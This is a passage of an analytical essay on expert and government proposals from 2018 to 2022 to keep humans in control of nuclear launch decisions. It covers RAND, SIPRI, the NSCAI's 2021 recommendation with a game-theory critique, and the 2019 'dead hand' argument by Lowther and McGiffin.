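CPSR was soon unable to press for a wider rule. Finn and DuPont write that the group ran into financial trouble and lost leaders as the Cold War thawed in 1989. The group later dissolved.

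## What did experts and think tanks propose from 2018 to 2022?

Machine learning revived the argument about computers and nuclear war, and most of those who took it up from 2018 were researchers at think tanks and universities. Diplomats at the United Nations were already discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Boulanin (2018), in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, pointed out that these talks had a "major blind spot" on nuclear weapons because they took place under a convention on conventional ones.

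Proposals that governments promise to let only humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons first appeared in 2020 and 2021. Earlier studies dealt with other dangers.

### Two routes to war that keep a human in charge

In May and June 2017 RAND, an American policy research organisation, held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* At the first workshop 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, worked through four imagined crises. In one, Pakistan halts an Indian invasion with short-range nuclear weapons. In another, a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbours. At the second, in San Francisco, 19 people, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the US national laboratories, debated what AI could do. At the third, 15 people,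 some from the Army, the Defense Secretary's office and the State Department, considered how governments might respond.

Participants agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but not on how it would do so. Geist and Lohn noted that participants were more interested in AI safety than is typical in their fields. People who expect AI to change little were therefore probably underrepresented, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

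In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lohn and Geist (2018) argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a weapon. A computer that fires missiles was not their main worry, and they thought the United States was unlikely to put its launchers or command systems under autonomous control.

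It could do so by helping a state find its enemy's missiles. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail, which are hard to track. A state that can retaliate after an attack has what strategists call a second-strike capability, which gives its enemies little reason to strike first. If software could track every launcher, that protection would disappear.

RAND's modelling shows why this is difficult. A launcher can drive away between the last sighting and when the warhead arrives. If it can go in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the flight time, so a weapon that arrives in half the time has a quarter of the area to cover. In the model, an attacker using submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. An attacker with accurate nuclear cruise missiles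 close to the target would need only one or two. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough.

Better software would therefore not make mobile missiles vulnerable unless the attacker also had weapons nearby. But even a mistaken belief that they are vulnerable might lead their owner to build more weapons, or to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Geist and Lohn thought this fear partly explained Russia's renewed investment in large silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to launch during an attack.

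Their most specific proposal, which follows from the model, is that states could make verifiable agreements not to base weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Part of the proposal's appeal is that it places no limit on AI, since an inspector can find a missile battery more easily than software.

The other danger was an AI adviser that leaders trusted too much. A program had recently beaten the world champion at Go, and its developers had moved on to StarCraft, a computer game with armies and supply lines. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders would then probably value its suggestions at least as much as those of their human advisers. Some participants were sure that no one would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine it.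 Opinion seemed to divide by generation.

Success at games and everyday tasks is poor evidence of how such an adviser would perform in a nuclear crisis. Unlike route-planning software, whose users all want it to work, a nuclear adviser would have an enemy who wants it to fail. The enemy could break into the system, corrupt the examples it learns from, or feed it misleading inputs once it is in service. Geist and Lohn imagined an attacker who discovers a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software classifies as safe, even as the missiles approach their targets.

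A promise that a human will decide would not remove either of these dangers, because in both a human does decide, in one case out of fear of losing his missiles and in the other on bad advice.

Geist and Lohn sorted opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought nuclear war was too complex, and the data too scarce, for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and some of them would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few participants had seen earlier attempts to write such algorithms firsthand, and the results had left them uneasy. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy could fool the software. A state that can hide its launchers from an AI has less to fear from it, but a state that expects to fool its enemy's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

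The workshops produced little support for a ban. Most participants at the third workshop doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and some thought it would take measures as extreme as interning AI researchers. At the second workshop, several AI researchers had suggested that governments could control the technology through the few factories that make graphics processors, but many others were sceptical. Geist and Lohn ended by calling on all nuclear powers to help build institutions that limit nuclear risk, and to start talks involving diplomats, officers and engineers while the technology matured.

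### The states with most reason to automate

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave more attention to automated launch itself in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Michael Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, Paul Scharre worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Alexander Velez-Green was a defence analyst. They reasoned from Cold War history, accidents with automated systems and experiments on how people use such systems, and collected no new data.

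Their central argument is that a state's incentive to automate depends on whether it expects its weapons and leaders to survive a first strike. A state that is confident its weapons would survive can wait and check a warning, because it could still retaliate if the warning proved true. Automation would save it some minutes that it does not badly need and expose it to a new kind of accident. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of accident in return for faster warning, launch authority that passes to others automatically, or nuclear-armed drones that are harder to destroy on the ground.

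The same fear affects how a state sets up its warning system. Any such system can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is, and reducing one error usually increases the other. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry more about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks because they doubt that their sensors would detect a sudden, precise strike on their nuclear forces. China was investing heavily in AI for decision support, partly to address this problem.

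A second, domestic motive is fear of a coup. A government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them without depending on the rest of the officer corps.

Most of the historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to relieve their own leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. That would explain why Moscow kept it secret, since a system meant to frighten the Americans would have had to be public. But insecurity may make a state more willing to automate without making it willing to remove people altogether. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear losing their ability to launch a second strike, and they still seem to have left the final decision to officers.

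Horowitz and colleagues gave another Soviet example, VRYAN, a KGB computer program that tracked the balance of forces between the superpowers. It was supposed to show the leadership when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that agreed with what the leaders already believed. The program turned these reports into numbers, and the leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers more than they would have trusted an argument. In November 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack.

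VRYAN is the closest historical parallel to the trusted adviser that worried RAND's participants. It is unclear how much harm VRYAN did, because the leaders were afraid before they had it, and their fear biased the data. They might have reached the same conclusion by reading the reports themselves.

The argument about incentives implies that the states that can most easily promise human control are the ones whose promise matters least. Horowitz and colleagues expected the United States to keep its existing systems. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. Their analysis also suggests that British missile submarines are fairly safe, since an enemy would need a very large number of sensors to track them even in the narrow waters around Ireland. A promise would restrain more if it came from Russia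 or China, or from a state with a smaller arsenal, such as Pakistan or North Korea. But those governments also have the most reason to refuse, or to abandon the promise in a crisis, when they are most afraid.

States with secure arsenals also affect how tempting automation is to others. American work on tracking launchers, missile defence and fast conventional strikes adds to rivals' fear of a disarming attack, which makes them want to automate. An American promise about its own launches does not reduce that fear. Horowitz and colleagues considered much of it exaggerated, because a state would have to find and destroy all of an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines at almost the same time, and one surviving warhead could still destroy a city. But a government that wrongly believed itself vulnerable might delegate launch authority anyway.

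Horowitz and colleagues advised policymakers who were modernising nuclear arsenals to use automation in ways that reduce accidents and false alarms and increase human control. They described keeping a human in the loop as well-intentioned but no guarantee. They did not propose a pledge by the insecure states.

Their best evidence comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when operators of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases the operators made the final decision to fire, and they believed an automated system that was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Flight simulator experiments found the same tendency. Participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not report, and sometimes followed it against their training. The Patriot case is stronger evidence because it involved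 professionals in a real war, though operators firing at a single aircraft have far less reason to hesitate than someone with a nuclear weapon.

Horowitz and colleagues also suggested a modest remedy, which was to have warning screens show what the sensors detected and let officers interpret it. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov's screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected a flash of light. Officers would need more time to work out what the data meant, and they have little, but they would know which information was measured and which was inferred.

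### SIPRI's rule for warning and launch

The people at RAND's workshops came largely from American institutions. SIPRI involved people from more countries in a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, with workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul. The project produced three volumes of essays, on Euro-Atlantic, East Asian and South Asian views, and then a final report in June 2020 by Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman and three colleagues. Russian, Indian and Pakistani experts took part, so the project included views from some of the states that Horowitz and colleagues argue have the most reason to automate.

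SIPRI's participants were less inclined to blame AI. In one scenario, a state struck first because its software predicted that an enemy was preparing to attack. A Russian expert doubted that anyone could build such software, because programmers would have to rely on wargames and would probably build in their own country's assumptions about the enemy. Others doubted that leaders would act on such a prediction without confirming it from other sources.

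Some participants thought it more plausible that a weaker state, such as North Korea, would turn to nuclear weapons because it could not match an enemy's AI-enhanced conventional forces. Indian and Pakistani participants warned of disinformation, since a crisis could begin if just one state believed a faked report. SIPRI concluded that political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much as the technology in all these scenarios.

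SIPRI recommended four measures to states and international organisations:

- Teach officials, industry and civil society what the risks are.
- Adopt transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce rivals' fear and misreading of each other.
- Work together on the problems that AI causes and on using AI to support arms control.
- Discuss and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

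The fourth is the broadest. SIPRI's discussion of technical and organisational measures suggests what such limits might include. States should keep early-warning systems separate from launch-command systems, with humans as the link between them. Humans should make the final interpretation of warnings and intelligence, and only humans should be able to authorise a launch.

SIPRI based these rules partly on the Petrov incident, which it took as proof that human common sense can act as a fail-safe. Podvig's account gives that reading less support, because the 1983 alarm had apparently reached the General Staff regardless of what Petrov did. But the case for separating the systems does not depend on Petrov. If the sensors have no electronic connection to the missiles, an error in the warning software cannot start a launch by itself, even if the officer's judgment is no more reliable than the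 software.

Choosing between a treaty and unilateral measures was harder. A treaty carries the most weight, but negotiations can take decades and may produce only weak terms that every party will accept. A government can adopt a unilateral measure quickly, but it can drop the measure just as easily, and its rivals may never follow. SIPRI regarded confidence-building measures as a useful compromise, because states can agree on them more easily than on a treaty and can still include some form of verification.

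SIPRI was also pessimistic about the forums where states could negotiate. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already covered too many subjects and had too few technical specialists. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had produced nothing substantial for two decades. SIPRI saw the most promise in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can set up groups of government experts and draft resolutions. The resolutions are not legally binding but can help set a norm.

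Experts also met unofficially, without committing their governments. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a dialogue between American and Chinese experts from 2019. The Center for Strategic and International Studies brought together American, British and French experts.

### The promise becomes a proposal

Two American papers from 2021 turned the principle of human authorisation into commitments that governments could announce. In *AI and International Stability*, published by the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre listed confidence-building measures that states could adopt for military AI. The two nuclear measures were agreements to keep strict human control over launch decisions and not to deploy nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms.

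Horowitz and colleagues explained the concern about uncrewed platforms in a 2019 paper. A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine or vehicle that carries a weapon until someone fires it, while a delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that takes the warhead to its target. Missiles have always flown without a crew, but a platform goes out on patrol and is supposed to come back. If nobody is aboard, control of the weapon depends on a radio link and software.

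Such a patrol could appeal to a state that fears attack, because a drone that refuels in the air could stay up for several days, out of reach of a strike on its base. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown for at most about 40 hours. But radio links can fail, and in 2011 an American stealth drone crashed in Iran, which kept it. A similar accident with a nuclear-armed drone would at best cause a diplomatic crisis, and at worst the other side might mistake it for an attack.

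A ban on uncrewed platforms would not clearly apply to Poseidon, the Russian nuclear drone, because it is a delivery vehicle that a submarine can launch. Poseidon's long travel time raises a different problem. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. A human would have ordered the attack, but the two governments might want to end the war during that time, and the warhead would still explode if the operators could not recall the weapon.

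The second paper came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, and M. Nina Miller recommended that every state with nuclear weapons adopt policies, and make public declarations, on the role of human operators in its nuclear systems or on limits to the use of AI in those systems. They also wanted the United States to prioritise research on fail-safe methods for using AI where mistakes would be very serious, and called for more international discussion of possible norms, limits or bans.

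A declaration suited the circumstances SIPRI had described because it required no negotiating forum or agreed definition of AI, and one state could make one before others did. In the same year, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also recommended a public commitment to human authorisation.

A declaration is a weak safeguard because an insecure state can make one and automate anyway. Horowitz and colleagues described the reverse problem in 2019. A state might want to deter its enemies by announcing that its retaliation was automatic, much as a driver in a game of chicken might tear out his steering wheel. But automation is a matter of software, so a state could not easily show whether it had automated its retaliation.

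### Agreement on launch, disagreement on warning

| Work | Date | What it would bar | What it would still allow | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, RAND | 2018 | No use of AI; possibly the basing of certain weapons near mobile launchers | AI in warning, intelligence and advice, after testing against deception | Verifiable agreements on basing; shared institutions |
| Horowitz and colleagues | 2019 | Nothing outright | Automation that reduces accidents and false alarms and increases human control | Internal policy |
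| SIPRI | 2020 | Machine authorisation of launch; a direct link from warning to launch systems | AI in warning and intelligence, with humans as final interpreters | Internal rules; confidence-building measures; agreed limits |
| Horowitz and Scharre | 2021 | Machine control of launch decisions; uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Other uses in nuclear forces | Agreements between states as confidence-building measures |
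| Hruby and Miller, Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2021 | Whatever limits each state declares | Uses outside those limits | Internal policies and unilateral statements, with norms or bans to follow |

None of these authors wanted a machine to authorise a launch, but they came from a small community. Horowitz and Scharre co-wrote two of the five works, and the 2019 paper drew on RAND's. The position was also easy to agree on, because most governments would be giving up something they were not known to have. The best-known dissent came from Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system.

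Experts disagreed about using AI in early warning because better software might remove one cause of accidental war and introduce another. Geist and Lohn wrote that a more reliable warning system would make launch on warning less dangerous, but that a state confident it could predict its enemy's reactions might take risks that uncertainty would have prevented.

The disagreement continued after 2022. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews work by writers who expect AI to make warning more accurate and by others who expect it to fail. It cites Horowitz and colleagues for both views, on how fast AI can process data and on the lack of real data to train it.

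These views are compatible because "early warning" covers two tasks. One is to search satellite images and signals for something unusual. Software is good at this, and an analyst can check what it finds. The other is to judge from such signs whether an enemy is about to attack, which Horowitz and colleagues thought extremely difficult for any program. A state preparing to strike first may look just like one that fears an attack and is preparing to launch quickly in response. And if the enemy's leaders haven't yet decided whether to attack, there is no decision for the software to detect.

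Borning's objection about testing applies here too. Horowitz and colleagues feared that a good peacetime record would give leaders a false sense of security. RAND's participants expected the most dangerous period to come just after a state began using a new system, before anyone had learned its limits. They thought AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But a government would have trouble telling when AI had reached that point, because there would be no real attacks to measure its mistakes against.

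## What did the US National Security Commission on AI recommend in 2021, and was its reasoning sound?

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) took up the idea that only humans should authorise nuclear use. Congress had created the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to advise Congress and the president. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. Other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle.

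The commission's main job was to study how the United States could keep its technological lead, but Congress also asked it to examine the risks of military AI. A column in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, quotes part of the mandate that covers "escalation dynamics", the ways a conflict can grow. That brought nuclear weapons within the commission's scope.

The commission published a draft in early January 2021 and discussed it at an online public meeting on 25 January. Members approved the final version unanimously and submitted it on 1 March, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The nuclear recommendation takes up about one of its more than 700 pages. The nuclear passage in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) is almost identical to the final one, so anyone outside the commission who influenced it probably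 did so before January.

### Whom the commission heard from

The Arms Control Association organised an informal discussion between arms control experts and representatives of the commission on 24 November 2020. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described the meeting in the association's magazine. The experts feared that commanders who relied too heavily on AI in battle might escalate too soon. If both sides did so, the fighting could move too fast for anyone to understand or stop, and could end in the unintended use of nuclear weapons. The experts asked for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, automated "tripwires" to stop a command system from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China about these dangers.

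Klare wrote that the commission adopted all of these requests "in one form or another". It did suggest that the United States, Russia and China agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, including for nuclear weapons, and the unusual phrase makes it likely that the meeting had some effect. But the experts' main request was for human control over every decision involving nuclear weapons, while the commission's recommended statement covered only the decision to authorise their use.

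The idea had other possible sources. SIPRI had recommended human authorisation in June 2020, and the commission cited Horowitz and Scharre's paper on confidence-building measures, though for a different proposal. The commission also knew that Chinese experts were reluctant to say China would make such a commitment, so someone had already raised the idea with them in unofficial talks.

In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent the commission a joint comment, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. All three study or campaign on dangers from advanced technology. Their comment listed nuclear command among the complex systems in which an AI failure, whether accidental or malicious, could endanger national security. They wanted the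 first uses of AI in such systems to reduce risk, for example by watching for abnormal behaviour and alerting staff.

They asked for "human oversight" of AI systems with partial or full control over highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular", rather than a promise that only humans would authorise a launch. Read literally, this would let a machine control a nuclear weapon as long as a person supervised it (a human on the loop). The commission worded its recommendation on launch more strictly but said less about the rest of nuclear command.

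### What the commission recommended

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of its final report, the commission urged the United States to state publicly that decisions to authorise nuclear employment "must only be made by humans, not by an AI-enabled or autonomous system". It wanted this statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The 2022 review included a similar commitment. The commission also wanted the United States to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment.

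The commission presented this as existing policy. It quoted the 2020 edition of the Defense Department's handbook on nuclear matters, under which the president must explicitly authorise any use of nuclear weapons. That rule covers who must authorise use but does not mention machines, so a president who approved an automatic retaliation system in advance could claim to have explicitly authorised its launch. The commission's sentence would make that claim harder to defend because it names AI and autonomous systems, but it would not rule the claim out because it does not specify when the human must decide.

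The commission argued that saying this in public would show that the United States used AI responsibly, might encourage other countries to make the same promise, and would reduce rivals' fear of a sudden "AI-enabled" American attack. The last reason is only partly convincing. A promise to require human authorisation might calm a government that worries about faulty American software starting a war, but not one that worries about American software finding its mobile missiles, which Geist and Lohn had considered the more serious danger.

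The commission was not confident that Russia and China would agree. Citing a 2018 magazine article, it wrote that Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system "to automate nuclear launch authorization". The better evidence on this system, known as Perimeter, suggests that officers at a command post still had to authorise the launch, so the commission probably overstated how automated it was. If neither country would make the promise, the commission wanted the United States to lead an international campaign condemning their refusal.

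That threat fits badly with the aim of reassurance. A government's promise is useful evidence of its intentions if it could comfortably have refused, so rivals learn less from a promise made to escape condemnation. But a campaign might make it more embarrassing for a government to break the promise later.

Two footnotes limit the recommendation. In one, the commission wrote that AI should assist with some parts of nuclear command, such as early warning, detecting launches, and combining data from several sensors to check a report from one of them. It hoped this could eliminate false detections. In June 1980 officers made such checks by telephone, and software could make them much faster. But an officer who sees only a combined assessment may find it harder to tell which sensor is wrong. The recommendation would therefore still let AI shape much of what a president knows when deciding whether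 to launch.

In the other footnote, the commission conceded that some leaders might automate launch because they trusted machines more than people to carry out their orders. It thought a political agreement was unlikely to solve that problem, though offering one would draw attention to irresponsible behaviour. This concession is significant because such leaders would have a reason to automate that does not depend on what their rivals do.

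### Why it rejected a ban on autonomous weapons

In the same chapter the commission opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that properly designed and tested weapons of this kind could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. In its view, once a person had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, a machine could carry out the remaining steps and people would still be responsible for the result.

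The commission also raised practical objections to a treaty. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to examine the code inside weapons at short notice, which few states would allow. Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be "empty", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If American allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces might find it harder to fight together.

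The draft said that a treaty was not in American or international interests, and the final version added the word "currently". Both versions left open the possibility of regulating particular technologies once verification became feasible.

The commission opposed a weapons treaty partly because nobody could verify it and Russia and China would not keep it, yet it wanted those two governments to make a nuclear promise that nobody could verify either. What the United States would give up under each agreement partly explains this apparent inconsistency. A weapons treaty would have taken away systems the commission thought the United States needed, so American forces would have been worse off if others cheated. The nuclear promise would take away nothing the United States planned to build.

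This is a good reason for the United States to make the promise, but it doesn't explain why a Russian or Chinese promise would be worth having. The commission used game theory to explain that.

### Can an unverifiable promise solve a prisoner's dilemma?

The commission acknowledged that joint promises to require human authorisation "would not be verifiable". It argued that such promises could still be stabilising because they addressed "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them.

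Whether this works depends on how much a state gains by automating alone. Suppose two rivals each choose between restraint (leaving launch authorisation to humans) and automation. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| The state's choice | The rival's choice | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
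| Restraint | Restraint | 4 | 4 |
| Restraint | Automation | 0 | 0 |
| Automation | Restraint | 5 | 3 |
| Automation | Automation | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by automating instead of 4, and if the rival automates, it gets 2 instead of 0. Both states therefore automate and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Promises don't change this, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by automating. States that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes enforce restraint by punishing cheating, but they would have to detect it first, and these promises are unverifiable.

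The assurance game differs in one number, since automating alone pays 3. Now the best response to restraint is restraint, and the best response to automation is automation. A state's choice depends on the probability, p, that it gives to its rival's restraint:

expected payoff from restraint = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

expected payoff from automation = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two-thirds. A state that puts p at 50 per cent expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from automation, so it automates. If it puts p at 80 per cent, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from automation, so it does not automate.

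The commission's argument fits the assurance game, though it used the other game's name. Confidence in a rival's restraint removes a state's reason to automate only if the state would do worse by automating alone than by joining in mutual restraint. The wrong label would matter little if the commission had shown that this condition holds, but the commission did not discuss the condition.

The commission also did not explain how an unverifiable promise would make states confident that their rivals would hold back. In the assurance game, a state that secretly plans to automate also has a reason to make the promise, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back. A signature is evidence of restraint only if some of the governments that plan to automate would refuse to sign.

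Suppose a state is at first 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back from automating, and that every government planning to hold back would sign. If half of the governments planning to automate would also sign, the rival's signature raises the state's confidence to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 per cent, which is enough for the state to hold back too. If nine in ten of them would sign, its confidence rises only to 62.5 per cent, and it still automates.

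Some governments that wanted automation would probably refuse to make the promise, because automatic retaliation can deter an attack only if enemies know about it. A public promise might also make it harder to get a secret automation programme past officials who took the promise seriously. So even an unverifiable promise can be some evidence of what a government intends, though probably weaker evidence if the government keeps its nuclear procedures secret and punishes officials who talk.

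### Which game are nuclear-armed states playing?

The assurance game is a more plausible model than the prisoner's dilemma for a state whose weapons would survive a first strike. Such a state gains little from automation and risks a new kind of accident, as Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019, so it should prefer mutual restraint to automating alone.

However, a state that can safely wait after a warning may not need any assurance, because it loses little by holding back while its rival automates. If the payoff for restraint alone rises from 0 to 2.5 in the assurance game, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The United States, with its submarines at sea, is roughly in this position. An American promise would then be honest, but the United States' reason for keeping it would have little to do with any promise from Russia or China.

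A state that fears a coup, or an attack that would kill its leaders or destroy its weapons, has a reason to automate nuclear launch decisions even if its rival promises not to. For such a state, automating may be the better choice whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The commission's argument works for states that would rather keep humans in charge but might automate if they thought a rival had. They might worry that the rival's system would launch by mistake, or that their own officers would react too slowly to it. This is a reasonable guess about how some governments would behave, but no case is known. The Soviet Perimeter system is a poor test because Moscow kept it secret, so Washington had no announced system to copy.

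A crisis would make assurance harder even for these states, because each would need more confidence in its rival's restraint just when it trusted that rival least. Suppose that a state playing the assurance game expects a disarming attack, and its payoff for being the only one to show restraint falls from 0 to −4. It would then need to be more than six-sevenths (about 86 per cent) confident of its rival's restraint, instead of two-thirds.

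The commission's reasoning is therefore sound for some states but weakest for those most likely to automate launch decisions. Asking for the promise is still justified, because the United States would give up very little by making it, but a rival's signature would not be proof of restraint.

Lin (2025), writing in the Texas National Security Review, is more pessimistic and thinks international agreements to limit AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely, because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. This is a stronger objection to a treaty than to the commission's proposal, because a government can make a political statement without admitting inspectors. Lin also argues that states can reduce the risks from their own use of AI, which doesn't require trusting anyone else.

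### How people received the proposal

Most commentary focused on other parts of the report. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* covered the January draft and mentioned the nuclear promise only after the commission's opposition to a ban. In March the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* also led with the ban. Noel Sharkey, a professor who opposed the commission's position on autonomous weapons, called its work "a shocking and frightening report" and complained that it could spread weapons that decide whom to kill. The Law Society of Ireland's *Killer robots get go-ahead in US report* also quoted his "shocking and frightening" remark.

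Supporters paid the nuclear recommendation little more attention. Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security praised the report in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*. They expected its judgements on autonomous weapons to be the most controversial part and mentioned human control of nuclear weapons in half a sentence. The Cipher Brief's columnist called the nuclear promise one of the commission's "most dramatic" recommendations, but did not want readers to treat nuclear and other weapons as the report's main point.

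Critics on the left objected to the commission's whole approach to China. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* warned of a new arms race and faulted the commission for rejecting a weapons ban on the grounds that China and Russia could not be trusted. The article acknowledged that the commission had cautioned against giving machines too much power over life and death.

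Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued in *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2021) that the commissioners had assumed an arms race with China instead of asking how to calm it. She also pointed out that several of them came from companies, agencies and universities with an interest in more spending on AI. She had opposed automated nuclear command long before. In the Tech Policy Press interview *AI and National Security*, she recalled that she and colleagues at Xerox's research centre had helped to organise CPSR, the computer scientists' group that campaigned against launch on warning.

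Her criticism is fair to most of the report but less so to the chapter on autonomous weapons, which proposed regular talks with China and an agreement on encounters between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Her point about interests is somewhat relevant to the nuclear promise, because that restriction would not have required the armed forces or the technology companies to give up anything they were known to want.

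The proposal can be criticized as unambitious. The commission asked the United States to announce a rule that the commission said was already in force. It endorsed AI in early warning and said nothing in the chapter about launch on warning. It cited Horowitz and Scharre but did not take up their proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed launch platforms. Elsewhere in the report, it warned that AI would shorten military decisions from minutes to seconds and recommended that the United States respond by adopting the technology faster.

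A more ambitious proposal might not have won a unanimous vote from a commission whose main purpose was to speed up military AI. The narrow proposal was a statement the government could adopt without changing any equipment or war plan.

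## Who argued for automating launch, and how were they answered?

Very few people have argued in public for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The best-known are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command and control for the US Air Force. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they suggested that the United States might need its own version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is dead.

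### Deciding before the attack

Lowther and McGiffin began with the time a president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and the United States adapted with better sensors and communications. Lowther and McGiffin thought new Russian and Chinese weapons would make adapting much harder. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic gliders, launched by rocket, can turn in flight and conceal their target until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes, and a Russian firm was selling a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy might use such weapons first, to destroy American command posts and communications.

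In the procedure that Bruce Blair described, nobody briefs the president until about minute nine, so a missile that arrives in six minutes could kill him before he knows of the attack. Even in a slower attack, he would have only a few minutes, under extreme stress, to choose among options he has never rehearsed. If he made the choice in peacetime, he could take days over it and question his advisers. An enemy would also gain less by trying to kill him if it knew that retaliation no longer depended on his survival.

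Lowther and McGiffin therefore proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the response the president had approved for it, and direct the forces to carry it out. This predelegation to a machine goes further than Perimeter, which requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership before it acts. The American system could launch before anything had exploded, based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons.

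They also considered three alternatives. The first was to build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting new US land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. This would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and the country would have to accept that many Americans, perhaps including the leadership, would die before it responded. The second was to improve intelligence and strike first when an attack looked imminent, which they called contrary to American values but possibly better than destruction. The third was to station missiles near rivals' borders, so that those governments faced the same shortage of time and agreed to negotiate. They believed that similar pressure had produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but this approach would fail if one nuclear power, such as China,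 refused to take part.

Automating launch looks less extreme when compared with pre-emptive war, but it is harder to justify over survivable forces, because the United States already had those in its submarines.

Lowther and McGiffin were also less committed to automation than their title suggests. They wrote that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", that its failures were numerous, and that their main concern was the problem, not any particular solution. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man, and said he and McGiffin chose a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject.

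### How much would they automate?

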